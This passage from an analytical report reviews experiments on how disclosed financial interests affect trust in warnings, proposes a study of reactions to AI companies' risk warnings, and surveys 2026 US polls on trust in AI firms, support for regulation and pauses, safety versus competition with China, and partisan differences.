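Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to receive a positive message about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one or none. Each message was attributed to either a scientist or a journalist. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive message raised people's view of AI's environmental effect by about 21 points and the negative one lowered it by about 29. The messenger made almost no difference, with the negative message lowering opinions by 28 points when attributed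 to a scientist and by 30 when attributed to a journalist. Neither messenger had an obvious commercial interest, so the result does not show how people would respond to a message from a company.

Other AI experiments either did not vary the speaker or varied the speaker and the text together. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly gave AI experts a passage by the researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy or the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Each author's text was different, so any difference in the experts' responses could be due to the author or the text. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a set of "doomsday" articles but varied the technology and the wording, much as Hoes and Gilardi varied the content of their headlines.

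### Payment as damaging as fraud

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared an alleged conflict of interest with other reasons to doubt a scientist. They showed scientific claims, each from a named researcher, to 439 American students and later to 199 adults from an internet panel. In one, a Dr. Martinez said a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Participants read six of the claims alone and six followed by a sentence of criticism, such as an allegation that Martinez had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years.

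Participants then rated their attitude to the claim on a six-point scale. Barnes and colleagues compared these ratings with the average rating of the same claim without criticism.

| What participants learned | Change among students | Change among adults |
|---|---|---|
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
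| The scientist fabricated data in earlier research | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| The research had a flaw in its method | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

The conflict of interest lowered ratings by 0.41 standard deviations among students and 0.58 among adults. Fraud in the research itself lowered them by 0.51 and 0.50, respectively. Barnes and colleagues found no statistically reliable difference between the effects of the conflict of interest and the fraud. Neither attack on competence had a reliable effect.

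An allegation of payment did as much damage as one of fraud, which is odd because fabricated data are worthless as evidence, while a paid consultant may still have run a sound study. Perhaps either allegation was enough to make people ignore the scientist and return to what they would have thought without the claim. In the worked example of a company's warning, a reader who completely distrusts the speaker should likewise return to their earlier belief in the risk, but not go below it. Barnes and colleagues could not check this explanation because they never asked what people thought before reading the claim.

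If the results carry over to AI, critics will do more damage by saying that executives profit from their warnings, as the capture and marketing charges both do, than by saying that executives misunderstand the technology. However, the experiment's attacks on competence were fairly mild, and a stronger one, such as pointing to a record of failed predictions, might have worked better.

People had no reason to hold firm views about the foot powder, and Barnes and colleagues deliberately invented claims or chose obscure ones. But many people already have opinions about AI and about Altman or Musk, so a sentence about shares might change fewer minds.

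### A large effect on clinicians, and a cereal company

*Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* (Lacasse and Leo, 2011) found a much larger effect in a small group. Fifty doctors, nurses and other staff at an American hospital read about a fictional trial of an antidepressant for children. In one version, the professor presenting the trial took no money from industry. In the other, he received about $100,000 a year from the drug's maker, and a medical writer who was not named as an author had written the article.

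Participants answered five questions about the honesty and accuracy of what they had read, for a maximum of 35 points. Lacasse and Leo put the difference between the groups at 11 points, or 31 percent of that maximum. The average score was about 39 percent lower among participants who read about the conflict (14.7) than among those who did not (24.2). None of the ten physicians who read about the conflict would have recommended the drug for a child they cared about.

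The version with the conflict described a deception as well as a payment, since readers of the professor's article would have been misled about who wrote it. Lacasse and Leo acknowledged that they couldn't separate the effects of the two. They also disclosed that they belonged to a group that campaigns against misleading drug promotion. The result is probably more relevant to OpenAI's hidden sponsorship of a child-safety coalition than to Amodei's essays, which appear under his own name.

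An earlier, simpler experiment tested the effect of an employer's name on readers of the medical journal BMJ. They received an article on treating shingles whose authors were presented as either clinicians at a care centre or employees of a fictional drug company. Lacasse and Leo report that readers found the article less valid and believable when its authors were presented as company employees.

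Companies also affect how people see the organisations that work with them. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) told Americans about a planned study of the health effects of food. The partners were some combination of the cereal maker Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit. The first experiment had 526 participants and described a study of trans fats. Including Kellogg's lowered the partnership's perceived fairness by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale. The second had 627 participants and described a study of genetically modified grain, and the fall was 0.73 points.

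Adding independent partners only partly offset this. In the trans fat experiment, Kellogg's alone scored 3.64 for fairness, Kellogg's with all three other partners scored 4.56, and those three without Kellogg's scored 5.29. Besley and colleagues chose Kellogg's because students in an earlier test had viewed it more favourably than similar businesses, so a less popular company might have lowered the ratings more.

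Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a similar partnership. If people react to it as they did to Kellogg's partnership, they will trust a joint safety report more than one by Anthropic alone, but less than one by METR alone. But Besley and colleagues asked about research that had not yet produced findings, and people might care less about the partners once they could see the results.

### Doctors who barely reacted

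Two larger trials with doctors found little or no effect. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), 393 Dutch psychiatrists rated the credibility of a summary of a fictional antipsychotic drug trial. About half saw a notice that a drug company had funded the trial and that the second author was a consultant for the company. Their average rating was 4.64 out of ten, compared with 4.76 among those who saw no notice. The 95 percent confidence interval makes a fall of more than about half a point unlikely.

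The psychiatrists largely agreed that a pharmaceutical company can influence study results, rating that statement 8.0 out of 10 on average. Even those most worried about this influence did not judge the funded trial more harshly. Psychiatrists who had recently received a visit from a drug company's representative rated the summary 0.63 points higher than those who had not, regardless of its funding information. The visits may have raised their ratings, or doctors who accept visits may be more inclined to give high ratings anyway.

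In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 354 French general practitioners to read one summary of a drug trial with no disclosure, with the funder's name, or with both the funder's name and the authors' financial ties. The summaries described 75 real trials, all funded by industry and all favourable to the drug. On a scale from 0 to 10, doctors who saw both disclosures had 0.4 points less confidence in the conclusions than those who saw none. That difference could be due to chance, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.3 points to a rise of 0.4, so the trial can't rule out an effect as large as the one Barnes and colleagues found among students.

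The researchers used different scales, so the table also gives each change as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers.

| Study | Audience | Interest disclosed | Change in rating | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lacasse and Leo | 50 hospital clinicians | $100,000 a year and a hidden writer | −9.5 (scale of 5 to 35) | 32% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 199 adults | Financial conflict of interest | −0.83 (1 to 6) | 17% |
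| Besley and colleagues, trans fats | 526 adults | Kellogg's as a partner | −0.92 (1 to 7) | 15% |
| Besley and colleagues, grain | 627 adults | Kellogg's as a partner | −0.73 (1 to 7) | 12% |
| Barnes and colleagues | 439 students | Financial conflict of interest | −0.59 (1 to 6) | 12% |
| Buffel du Vaure and colleagues | 236 general practitioners | Company funding and authors' ties | −0.4 (0 to 10) | 4% |
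| Tijdink and colleagues | 393 psychiatrists | Company grant and a consultant author | −0.12 (1 to 10) | 1% |

Expertise can explain at most part of why some audiences reacted to a disclosed interest and others didn't, since the largest fall in the table came from hospital clinicians. Experts can check a trial's method for themselves, and the Dutch psychiatrists had plenty to find, because Tijdink and colleagues had deliberately given the trial they read a small sample and other weaknesses. Laypeople who read one sentence about foot powder could judge only the person who said it.

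The severity of the conflict probably matters too. Besley and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted scientists less as the money at stake grew. A hidden writer is also a more serious conflict than an ordinary research grant. Yet the French doctors reacted weakly to some serious conflicts. In 77 percent of the trials they read about, at least one author worked for the drug company.

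Differences in how prominently researchers disclosed the interest fit the results better. Lacasse and Leo described the conflict before they described the trial. Barnes and colleagues put the disclosure directly after the claim, and Besley and colleagues dropped participants who couldn't identify the partners. In the French and Dutch trials, the funding notice came at the end of the summary, where doctors are used to seeing such notices and may skip them. Doctors may also have assumed that a company had paid for a drug trial even when nobody told them.

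No experiment in the table varied prominence, expertise and severity separately, so this explanation is still a guess. If it is right, the words "Anthropic's chief executive" in the first line of a news story should affect readers more than a list of interests at the end of a policy paper, and a company could satisfy a disclosure rule without changing what most of its audience believes.

### When disclosure changes the advice

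In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the text, so the speaker couldn't react to the disclosure. A real speaker can. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published an experiment in which disclosure left listeners worse off. It went roughly as follows:

1. Some participants had to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. They earned more the closer they came.
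2. Other participants acted as advisers. They could examine the jar more closely, and each sent an estimator a suggestion.
3. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.
4. The researchers told some of the estimators how their adviser was paid, and the adviser knew that the estimator would find out.

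Advisers who gained when estimators guessed high suggested higher values than advisers who gained when estimators guessed accurately. Those who gained from high guesses suggested still higher values when the estimator knew about their interest. Estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

In a hypothetical example, a jar holds $18. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $22, and the estimator subtracts $2 and guesses $20. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $26, and the estimator subtracts $4 and guesses $22. The estimator's error doubles from $2 to $4, even though the estimator subtracts twice as much from the adviser's figure.

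Cain and his colleagues suggested two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and those who have disclosed an interest may feel less obliged to be fair because the listener has been warned. Either could happen in AI. A chief executive who first acknowledges that people accuse his company of hype might feel free to describe the danger more vividly. Amodei acknowledged such accusations in his September essay, but nobody can tell whether he would have written a milder one if he hadn't.

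The comparison with AI companies is limited because the advisers in the experiment were strangers who would not have to defend their advice later, while Anthropic will have to defend its predictions, at least those that outsiders can check. The timing of disclosure also matters. When a journalist reveals a sponsor after a campaign has begun, as happened to OpenAI's coalition, audiences should become more suspicious, and the sponsor can no longer adjust the messages it has already sent to compensate.

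### A company that warns about its own product

A drug company gains when a trial shows that its drug works, so readers who learn that the company funded the trial know to trust a favorable result less. A warning from an AI company is harder to interpret. Readers who think that frightening customers is bad for business will see it as a statement against interest and trust it more, while those who think it is marketing will trust it less. These reactions could cancel out in a large sample. If disclosure raised belief by 0.3 standard deviations in half the readers and lowered it by as much in the other half, the average effect would be zero, and a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that disclosure had no effect.

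In an experiment published in 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had participants read a political speech that sided with the environment against a polluting company. Participants who had reason to expect a pro-business speech, because the speaker had a background in business or was addressing supporters of business, thought him less biased and moved further towards his view.

The researchers distinguished two suspicions a listener might have. A speaker's background may have given him a one-sided view of the facts, or he may be hiding his real views to please his audience. Jacob Coxon's decision to give up his Anthropic shares answers the second suspicion much better than the first.

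A warning can also surprise people without requiring any sacrifice from the speaker. In 2023 many people would not have expected the head of an AI company to talk about extinction, so the warning may have seemed candid even if it did him no harm. By autumn 2026, audiences had heard such warnings for more than three years. The warnings might now seem less candid simply because people expect them, although the speakers may have more to lose than before.

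Tijdink and colleagues provide some evidence on how readers treat companies that report bad news about their own products. Half of the psychiatrists in their study read that a new drug was better than an existing one and had few side effects. The other half read that it was no better and had important side effects, and they rated this result as more credible than the first group rated the favourable one (5.10 versus 4.29). The gap was almost exactly the same whether or not the drug's maker had paid for the trial. It should have been wider when the maker paid if readers give special credit to statements against interest.

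This is weak evidence against the idea that audiences automatically reward a company for admitting a problem. The psychiatrists may hardly have registered the funding notice. Judging by the published intervals, the trial was also too small to rule out an extra half point of credit for the company. Tijdink and colleagues thought the psychiatrists trusted the bad news more because they knew journals publish too many favourable results.

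A job at OpenAI or Anthropic can make someone who warns about AI seem better informed as well as less trustworthy. Consulting for a foot powder company, by contrast, does not make a chemist much better at studying foot powder. Barnes and colleagues found that doubts about motive mattered far more than doubts about competence, but they did not test a speaker whose interest and expertise came from the same job.

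AI companies also keep selling what they warn about. If a food company announced that its cereal might be dangerous but kept selling it, customers could conclude that the danger was small or that the company was reckless. Concluding that the company was reckless would damage its reputation without weakening the warning, as concluding that the danger was small would. An experiment that measured only trust in the speaker would miss this difference.

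### An experiment that could answer the question

A good test would give people a warning of about 200 words that an AI system might escape its developer's control, along with a proposal for compulsory testing. The warning's wording would stay the same while the description of its author varied. Other participants would read a reassuring text of the same length, to show whether people treat a company's warnings differently from its reassurances.

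| Text | Description of the author | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Article on an unrelated subject | None | 769 |
| Warning | AI researcher, with no employer named | 1,537 |
| Warning | Professor with no company funding | 769 |
| Warning | Employee of a frontier developer | 1,537 |
| Warning | Employee whose shares would gain value from the proposed rule | 769 |
| Warning | Employee whose shares would lose value from the proposed rule | 769 |
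| Warning | Former employee who gave up shares to leave | 769 |
| Reassurance | AI researcher, with no employer named | 1,537 |
| Reassurance | Employee of a frontier developer | 1,537 |

The experiment needs a group that reads no warning as a baseline. If people who learn about the shares end up with the same view of AI as that group, they have ignored the warning. If they end up less worried, the warning has backfired. The two groups of employees with shares would show whether people adjust for the direction of an interest or simply distrust anyone who has one.

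The main outcome would be the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that participants give to an AI system escaping control within ten years. They would also rate how believable the text was, rate the author's expertise and honesty separately, and say whether they supported the testing rule. The researchers should ask about AI again two weeks later, because people may remember a claim after forgetting who made it. Before the experiment, they should also ask all participants whether they think warnings help or hurt AI companies, mixing this question with others to hide the study's purpose. The answers would help the researchers detect opposite reactions that cancel out in the average.

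The number of people the experiment needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations seems reasonable, since it is about half of what Barnes and colleagues found among students, and real disclosures are often less prominent than theirs. If answers on the 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, this effect would be five points. In the earlier invented example, the reader lowered the estimate by about 21 points after learning of a strong motive. An experiment large enough to detect a five-point difference would almost certainly detect a change that large.

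The table allows six planned comparisons:

- the warning without a named employer against no warning
- the employee against the author without a named employer
- the employee against the professor
- shares that would gain against shares that would lose
- the former employee against the current one
- the effect of naming the employer on the believability of a warning against its effect on the believability of a reassurance

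To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, each comparison would have to meet a threshold of 5 divided by 6, or about 0.83 percent. For a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, the number of people in each group is

*n* = 2 × (2.638 + 1.282)² ÷ *d*²

where 2.638 comes from the threshold and 1.282 from the 90 percent chance. With *d* at 0.2, the answer is 769 after rounding up. Buffel du Vaure and colleagues needed only 118 doctors in each group because they were looking for an effect of 0.5.

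The last comparison is between two differences, each with its own random error, so each of its four groups needs twice as many people, or 1,537. The whole experiment would need 9,993 participants, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three studies.

The researchers should keep everyone in the main analysis, including people who forget who wrote the text. A disclosure doesn't inform readers who overlook it, and an estimate of its effect in practice should include those readers. Besley and colleagues had good reason to drop such people, because they wanted to know how people judge a partner they have noticed.

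This design would not show whether disclosure makes companies exaggerate, as it did with the advisers in the coin-jar experiment. A companion experiment could ask professional speechwriters to draft a warning for an AI company from the same facts, and pay them according to how worried readers became. Half would know that readers would see the company's name and its financial interest. AI researchers who did not know which group had written each draft could then count the claims that went beyond the facts.

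## What polls of 2026 show about trust in the companies and support for regulation

No experiment has directly tested whether people who distrust AI companies also reject their warnings, so the best evidence comes from polls, nearly all of them American. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, about two weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 percent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 74 percent had little or no trust in those companies' executives.

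### People who distrust the companies and fear AI anyway

These percentages are so high that many people must hold both views. If 73 of every 100 adults are concerned and 74 distrust the executives, at least 47 must do both, which is nearly two-thirds of those who distrust the executives. By the same arithmetic, at least 60 of every 100 distrust the executives and want the safety standards, even if these slow AI development. The poll's margin of error was 3.5 points, so the true minimums could be a few points lower, but most people who distrust the executives still do not dismiss the danger.

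The totals do not reveal whether distrust makes people less concerned, because very different patterns would produce them.

| Possible pattern among 100 adults | Distrustful and concerned | Share of the distrustful who are concerned | Share of everyone else who is concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap | 47 | 64% | 100% |
| No link between distrust and concern | 54 | 73% | 73% |
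| Largest possible overlap | 73 | 99% | 0% |

Distrustful people could be much less worried than everyone else, if the overlap between distrust and worry is as small as possible, or the only people who worry, if it is as large as possible. Quinnipiac could settle this by comparing concern among people who trust the executives with concern among those who don't.

People can also be concerned about AI without believing a company's warning. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, described two worries that don't depend on anything an AI executive has said. He told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on humanity, and that his own main worry was a line of self-driving trucks taking his job.

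In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies more were less likely to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government more, or saw greater risks in AI, were more likely to support them. This held for both mild measures, such as slowing development, and outright bans. Other researchers had similarly found that people who trust the fuel industry are less likely to support regulating it.

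This correlation doesn't prove that losing trust in the companies makes people want regulation, but it is consistent with that explanation. Someone who thinks the developers are reckless has a reason to expect dangerous products, whatever the developers say about them.

The invented example from the start shows how this could offset a discount for self-interest. A reader who began at 20 percent and thought the company had some reason to warn falsely ended at about 43 percent. A more suspicious reader might think the company has a strong reason to warn falsely, but begin at 40 percent because they also think careless people are building the technology. After the same warning, this reader also ends at about 43 percent. A poll that recorded only their final estimates would not show that the warning raised the first reader's estimate by about 23 points and the second's by only about 3.

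In a four-day online Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. The question mixes distrust with fear. People who think the warnings are a trick would say they are not worried, as would people who think the companies have the danger under control, so the 73 percent leaves out those who distrust the companies most.

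In the same poll, 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Fifty-five percent thought slowing down would be a good thing and 13 percent a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. Distrust of the companies had not turned most people against a policy the companies supported. These results don't show whether the companies' support won anyone over, since many people wanted a slowdown long before the companies did.

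### What people distrust about the companies

From 13 to 15 May, CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults whether AI companies were "trying to encourage AI's use" for each of four purposes (CBS News, 2026). Seventy-eight percent said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share said the companies wanted to replace human workers. But 71 percent said the companies wanted to make scientific and medical advances, and 68 percent said they wanted to make people's tasks easier. At least 49 percent must have named both power and science, so at least about half the public thinks the companies have both selfish and well-meaning motives.

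The pollsters asked why companies promote AI, not why they warn about its risks, so the answers do not show what people think of the warnings.

Morning Consult came closer to that question when it asked Americans, for its *AI Trust Report 2026*, whether they agreed that AI companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products" and are upfront about risks. It also included statements about how useful the products are. People associated the companies most positively with access to information and scientific research, rather than with candour about risks.

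Warning the public about AI has not made Amodei noticeably more trusted, at least among young adults. CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*, published on 14 August, reports that 75 percent did not trust Amodei. The figure was about 70 percent for Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, 65 percent for Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and 81 percent for Alex Karp of Palantir, which sells data software to governments. Amodei did worse than Huang, who has complained of excessive alarm, which suggests that young people do not give executives credit for speaking openly about danger.

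But many respondents may not have known who Amodei was. TechSpot reports that 24 percent trusted him. Together with the 75 percent who did not, that is nearly everyone, and the figures for Karp add up to 100. It seems people had to choose between trust and distrust even if they had never heard of the person, and those who didn't know an AI executive might well choose distrust. The survey also came out a month before Amodei's essay, so it can't show how young people reacted to it.

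A question about trust can also be too broad. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026), from 13 November, asked about the leaders of all major AI companies as a group. Respondents could have been rating the leaders' honesty, competence, handling of personal data or politics. To learn how people weigh a warning, a pollster would need to ask separately whether the leaders know the risks and whether they tell the truth about them.

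Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, commissioned a poll on a narrower question. On 24 and 25 November 2025, it asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted AI developers "to adequately prioritize safety". Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that only 12 percent did and 70 percent did not. These voters distrust what companies do, but that is no reason to disbelieve a company that says its product is dangerous.

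Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center of the University of Pennsylvania reported in 2025 that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. The main reason was doubt about AI scientists' prudence, particularly a sense that their work was having unintended consequences. The result suggests that the public would still have some suspicion of a warning if it came from a university researcher instead of a company employee.

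Some people say they would trust AI companies more if the companies acted on their warnings. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports an 18 August poll of 1,000 adults about pausing AI development. Fifty-five percent said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, and 51 percent said it would increase their trust in AI companies. A pause would cost the companies money, so we would expect this result if people gave credit for statements against interest.

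The expected gains in trust are modest, though. Most of those who expected to trust the models more said "a little", and only 17 percent said "a lot". People are also poor at predicting how they would react to hypothetical events. Among those who said a pause would not affect their trust, 43 percent explained that it would not change their distrust of AI. Just Capital has its own reason to like the headline result, because it advises companies on public expectations and sells them data on how they compare with their peers.

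### How the alternative changes the answer

Whether a majority of Americans wants to halt AI development depends heavily on how pollsters ask. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that describes its polling as independent, surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 percent chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, but only 21 percent chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety and security standards.

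That is 42 points lower, although the ban's purpose was the same. Most of the people who chose the ban over no regulation evidently wanted some control over AI, and the ban was the only kind offered. The institute found a smaller effect with local data centres. Fifty-seven percent preferred banning them to allowing them without AI rules, but only 38 percent preferred a ban when the centres came with safety requirements.

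Other polls on slowing or stopping development used different wordings and samples. The Future of Life Institute (2025) commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Politico hired the London research firm Public First (not the political network Public First Action) to question 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the results.

| Poll | What people had to judge | Share in favour |
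|---|---|---|
| Just Capital, August 2026 | Pausing or slowing AI so that developers' releases could get more careful evaluation | 72% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, against no regulation | 63% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Whether slowing down would be a good thing | 55% |
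| Politico, September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks, against continuing | 48% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, against mandatory standards | 21% |

The order makes sense because Just Capital asked about either pausing or only slowing development and gave a good reason for it, while Politico offered the opposite policy as an alternative, and 22 percent said they did not know. Someone could cite the first row to claim that the public supports Coxon, or the last to claim that it supports Amodei, who ruled out a halt. A September CBS News poll of 2,051 adults also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, which is close to Amodei's position.

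Support for some form of regulation is more stable. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 percent for national-security testing of the most capable models to 78 percent for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. Opposition never exceeded 24 percent. The questions differed in policy as well as wording, so the 19-point range can't be attributed to wording alone.

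The wording of the institute's question also favored the most popular option, mandatory standards. Its description mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, while the description of no regulation made users responsible for any illegal activity. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on a more balanced choice, between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation. Respondents preferred strict regulation by 59 percent to 25, a clear lead but much smaller than the institute's 78 to 8.

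An even larger majority, 86 percent, agreed with the AI Policy Institute that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and this one mentioned no drawbacks. It also didn't specify how the switch would work, so the 86 percent could include people who would accept very different laws.

The sponsors of such polls usually have policy goals. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and Demand Progress commissioned its questions during the argument over whether Congress should override state AI laws. The AI Policy Institute says its purpose is to inform policymakers, but it claims a majority for AI safety in the title of its report. It did publish the wording of every question, and it says that YouGov repeated some of them in 2023 and got similar answers.

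Polls not sponsored by advocacy groups also find majorities for regulation, so the groups did not create the demand. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported independent standards, which is particularly strong evidence because the question mentioned slower development as a downside. The sponsors may have influenced the size of the majorities in their own polls and the policies respondents could choose between.

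Americans agree much less about who should regulate. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28 percent chose the technology industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62 percent preferred government-led standards and 24 percent preferred company-led ones. The two results are compatible if voters who want the government in charge disagree about which part of it should regulate. In August, Just Capital found that 23 percent wanted a federal agency like the one that approves medicines, and 18 percent wanted a coalition of AI companies. Respondents to CBS News' September poll wanted government and companies to manage AI together.

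Distrust of the government probably explains some of this. Two-thirds of the people CBS News polled in May doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. Bullock and colleagues found that people who trust the government more also tend to support regulation more, so distrust of an administration may weaken support for giving it new powers, even among people who fear AI.

### Safety or the race with China

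Some pollsters have presented AI as a choice between safety and international competition, as President Trump and the network behind Build American AI do. Large majorities chose safety. In the Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and two in ten favored developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Nine months later, 73 percent of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll said safe and responsible development was more important, and 23 percent said staying ahead of the rest of the world was.

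Poll questions that make people choose between controlling AI and competing with China hide the fact that many want both. The AP-NORC Center, which polls for the Associated Press, let people rate each goal separately. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (8 October 2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. If the second figure was 48 percent, at least 28 percent of adults must have rated both goals that highly.

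| Poll | Method | Safety | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Choose one | 80% for careful development | 20% for staying ahead of countries like China |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Choose one | 73% for safe development | 23% for staying ahead of the world |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Rate each separately | about 80% for human control | slightly under half for competing with China |

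Other results show that competition matters to people who favour caution. In Just Capital's poll, where 72 percent supported pausing or slowing development, 40 percent said that losing American technological or military dominance would be a major problem with a pause. A third said the same about falling behind Chinese models. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people and wanted slower development, but also thought it important for the United States to stay ahead of China.

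A politician could therefore accurately say either that most people put safety first or that many people worry about losing to China. That worry is compatible with both Anthropic's argument that democracies should keep their lead while they slow down and Trump's argument that they should not slow down at all.

These polls measure which goal people prefer after seeing both. They do not show what happens when someone hears about China for weeks and little about safety, as a paid social media campaign intends. To measure the effect of framing, pollsters would ask everyone the same question about regulation, but first mention China to a random half and loss of control over AI to the rest.

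### Democrats and Republicans

Both parties' voters are worried about AI, but the size of the difference between them varies greatly from question to question.

| Poll | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | Distrust AI companies to prioritise safety | 78% | 58% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Companies want to give themselves more power | 83% | 75% |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Government policy will not ensure appropriate use | 80% | 47% |
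| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory standards over no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 61% | 52% |
| Politico, mid-September 2026 | Pause AI development | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |

The AI Policy Institute calls the partisan differences negligible. That is true of the questions it emphasises, but its presentation makes Republican support look stronger than it is. The chart titled "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%" includes only the measures that did well. Elsewhere in the same report, Republican support is 61 percent for government-led standards and 49 percent for coordinating with allies.

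Republicans supported security measures more than Democrats did. Seventy-two percent of Republicans backed export controls to keep AI from adversaries, compared with 61 percent of Democrats, and Republican support for national-security testing was nine points higher. Democratic support was six points higher for government-led standards. A company seeking both parties' support for the same tests could describe them to Republicans as a defence against foreign enemies and to Democrats as consumer protection, though the institute did not test different descriptions of the same measure.

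AI still divides the parties less than regulation usually does. When Demand Progress asked voters to choose between two worries about the regulation of business in general, Democrats and Republicans differed by 34 points in how often they chose the first. On the same kind of question about AI, they differed by nine points. The Annenberg researchers found that politics had less to do with people's views of AI scientists than with their views of climate scientists.

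Trump's claim that talk of AI's dangers is a hoax could change that, if Republicans take their opinion from him. The table doesn't show that they have. The gap between the parties was five or nine points in June and about 25 in October, but the questions were different, and "too fast" may have divided the parties more than "mandatory standards" even before Trump made the claim. The gap on Demand Progress's question was already 20 points in November 2025, and in the Fox News poll a month later, Republicans were more willing than Democrats to forge ahead.

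Politico's poll was too early to show whether Trump's remark affected opinion. Polling ended on 15 September, the day before *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish report from Interia, carried the remark. Seventeen percent of Trump's 2024 voters and the same share of Kamala Harris's believed that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The totals rise to 61 percent of Trump voters and 72 percent of Harris voters when they include those who saw a significant or moderate risk. If Politico repeated the question, a sharp fall among Trump voters alone would suggest that his remark had an effect.

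Even that would not be proof, because Trump's voters would have heard many other things in the meantime. Researchers could isolate his influence by showing his remark to a random half of a group of Republicans and an unrelated statement to the other half, then asking both groups about AI. In a second version, they could attribute the same words to a Democrat to test whether people respond to the argument or the party.

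So far Trump has not persuaded the country as a whole. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Most Republicans and most Democrats in the poll thought it was highly important to keep AI under human control.

The AI companies are acquiring political reputations. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, told Axios (2026) in May that Americans had seen big technology firms as progressive for a decade, but that the AI firms in his survey had now shifted to the right, "with the exception of Anthropic". If this continues, Republicans may discount a warning from Anthropic because of its quarrel with the administration, and Democrats may discount one from OpenAI because of its president's donations. These reactions would have little to do with the companies' commercial interests.

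### Concern before, during and after the warnings

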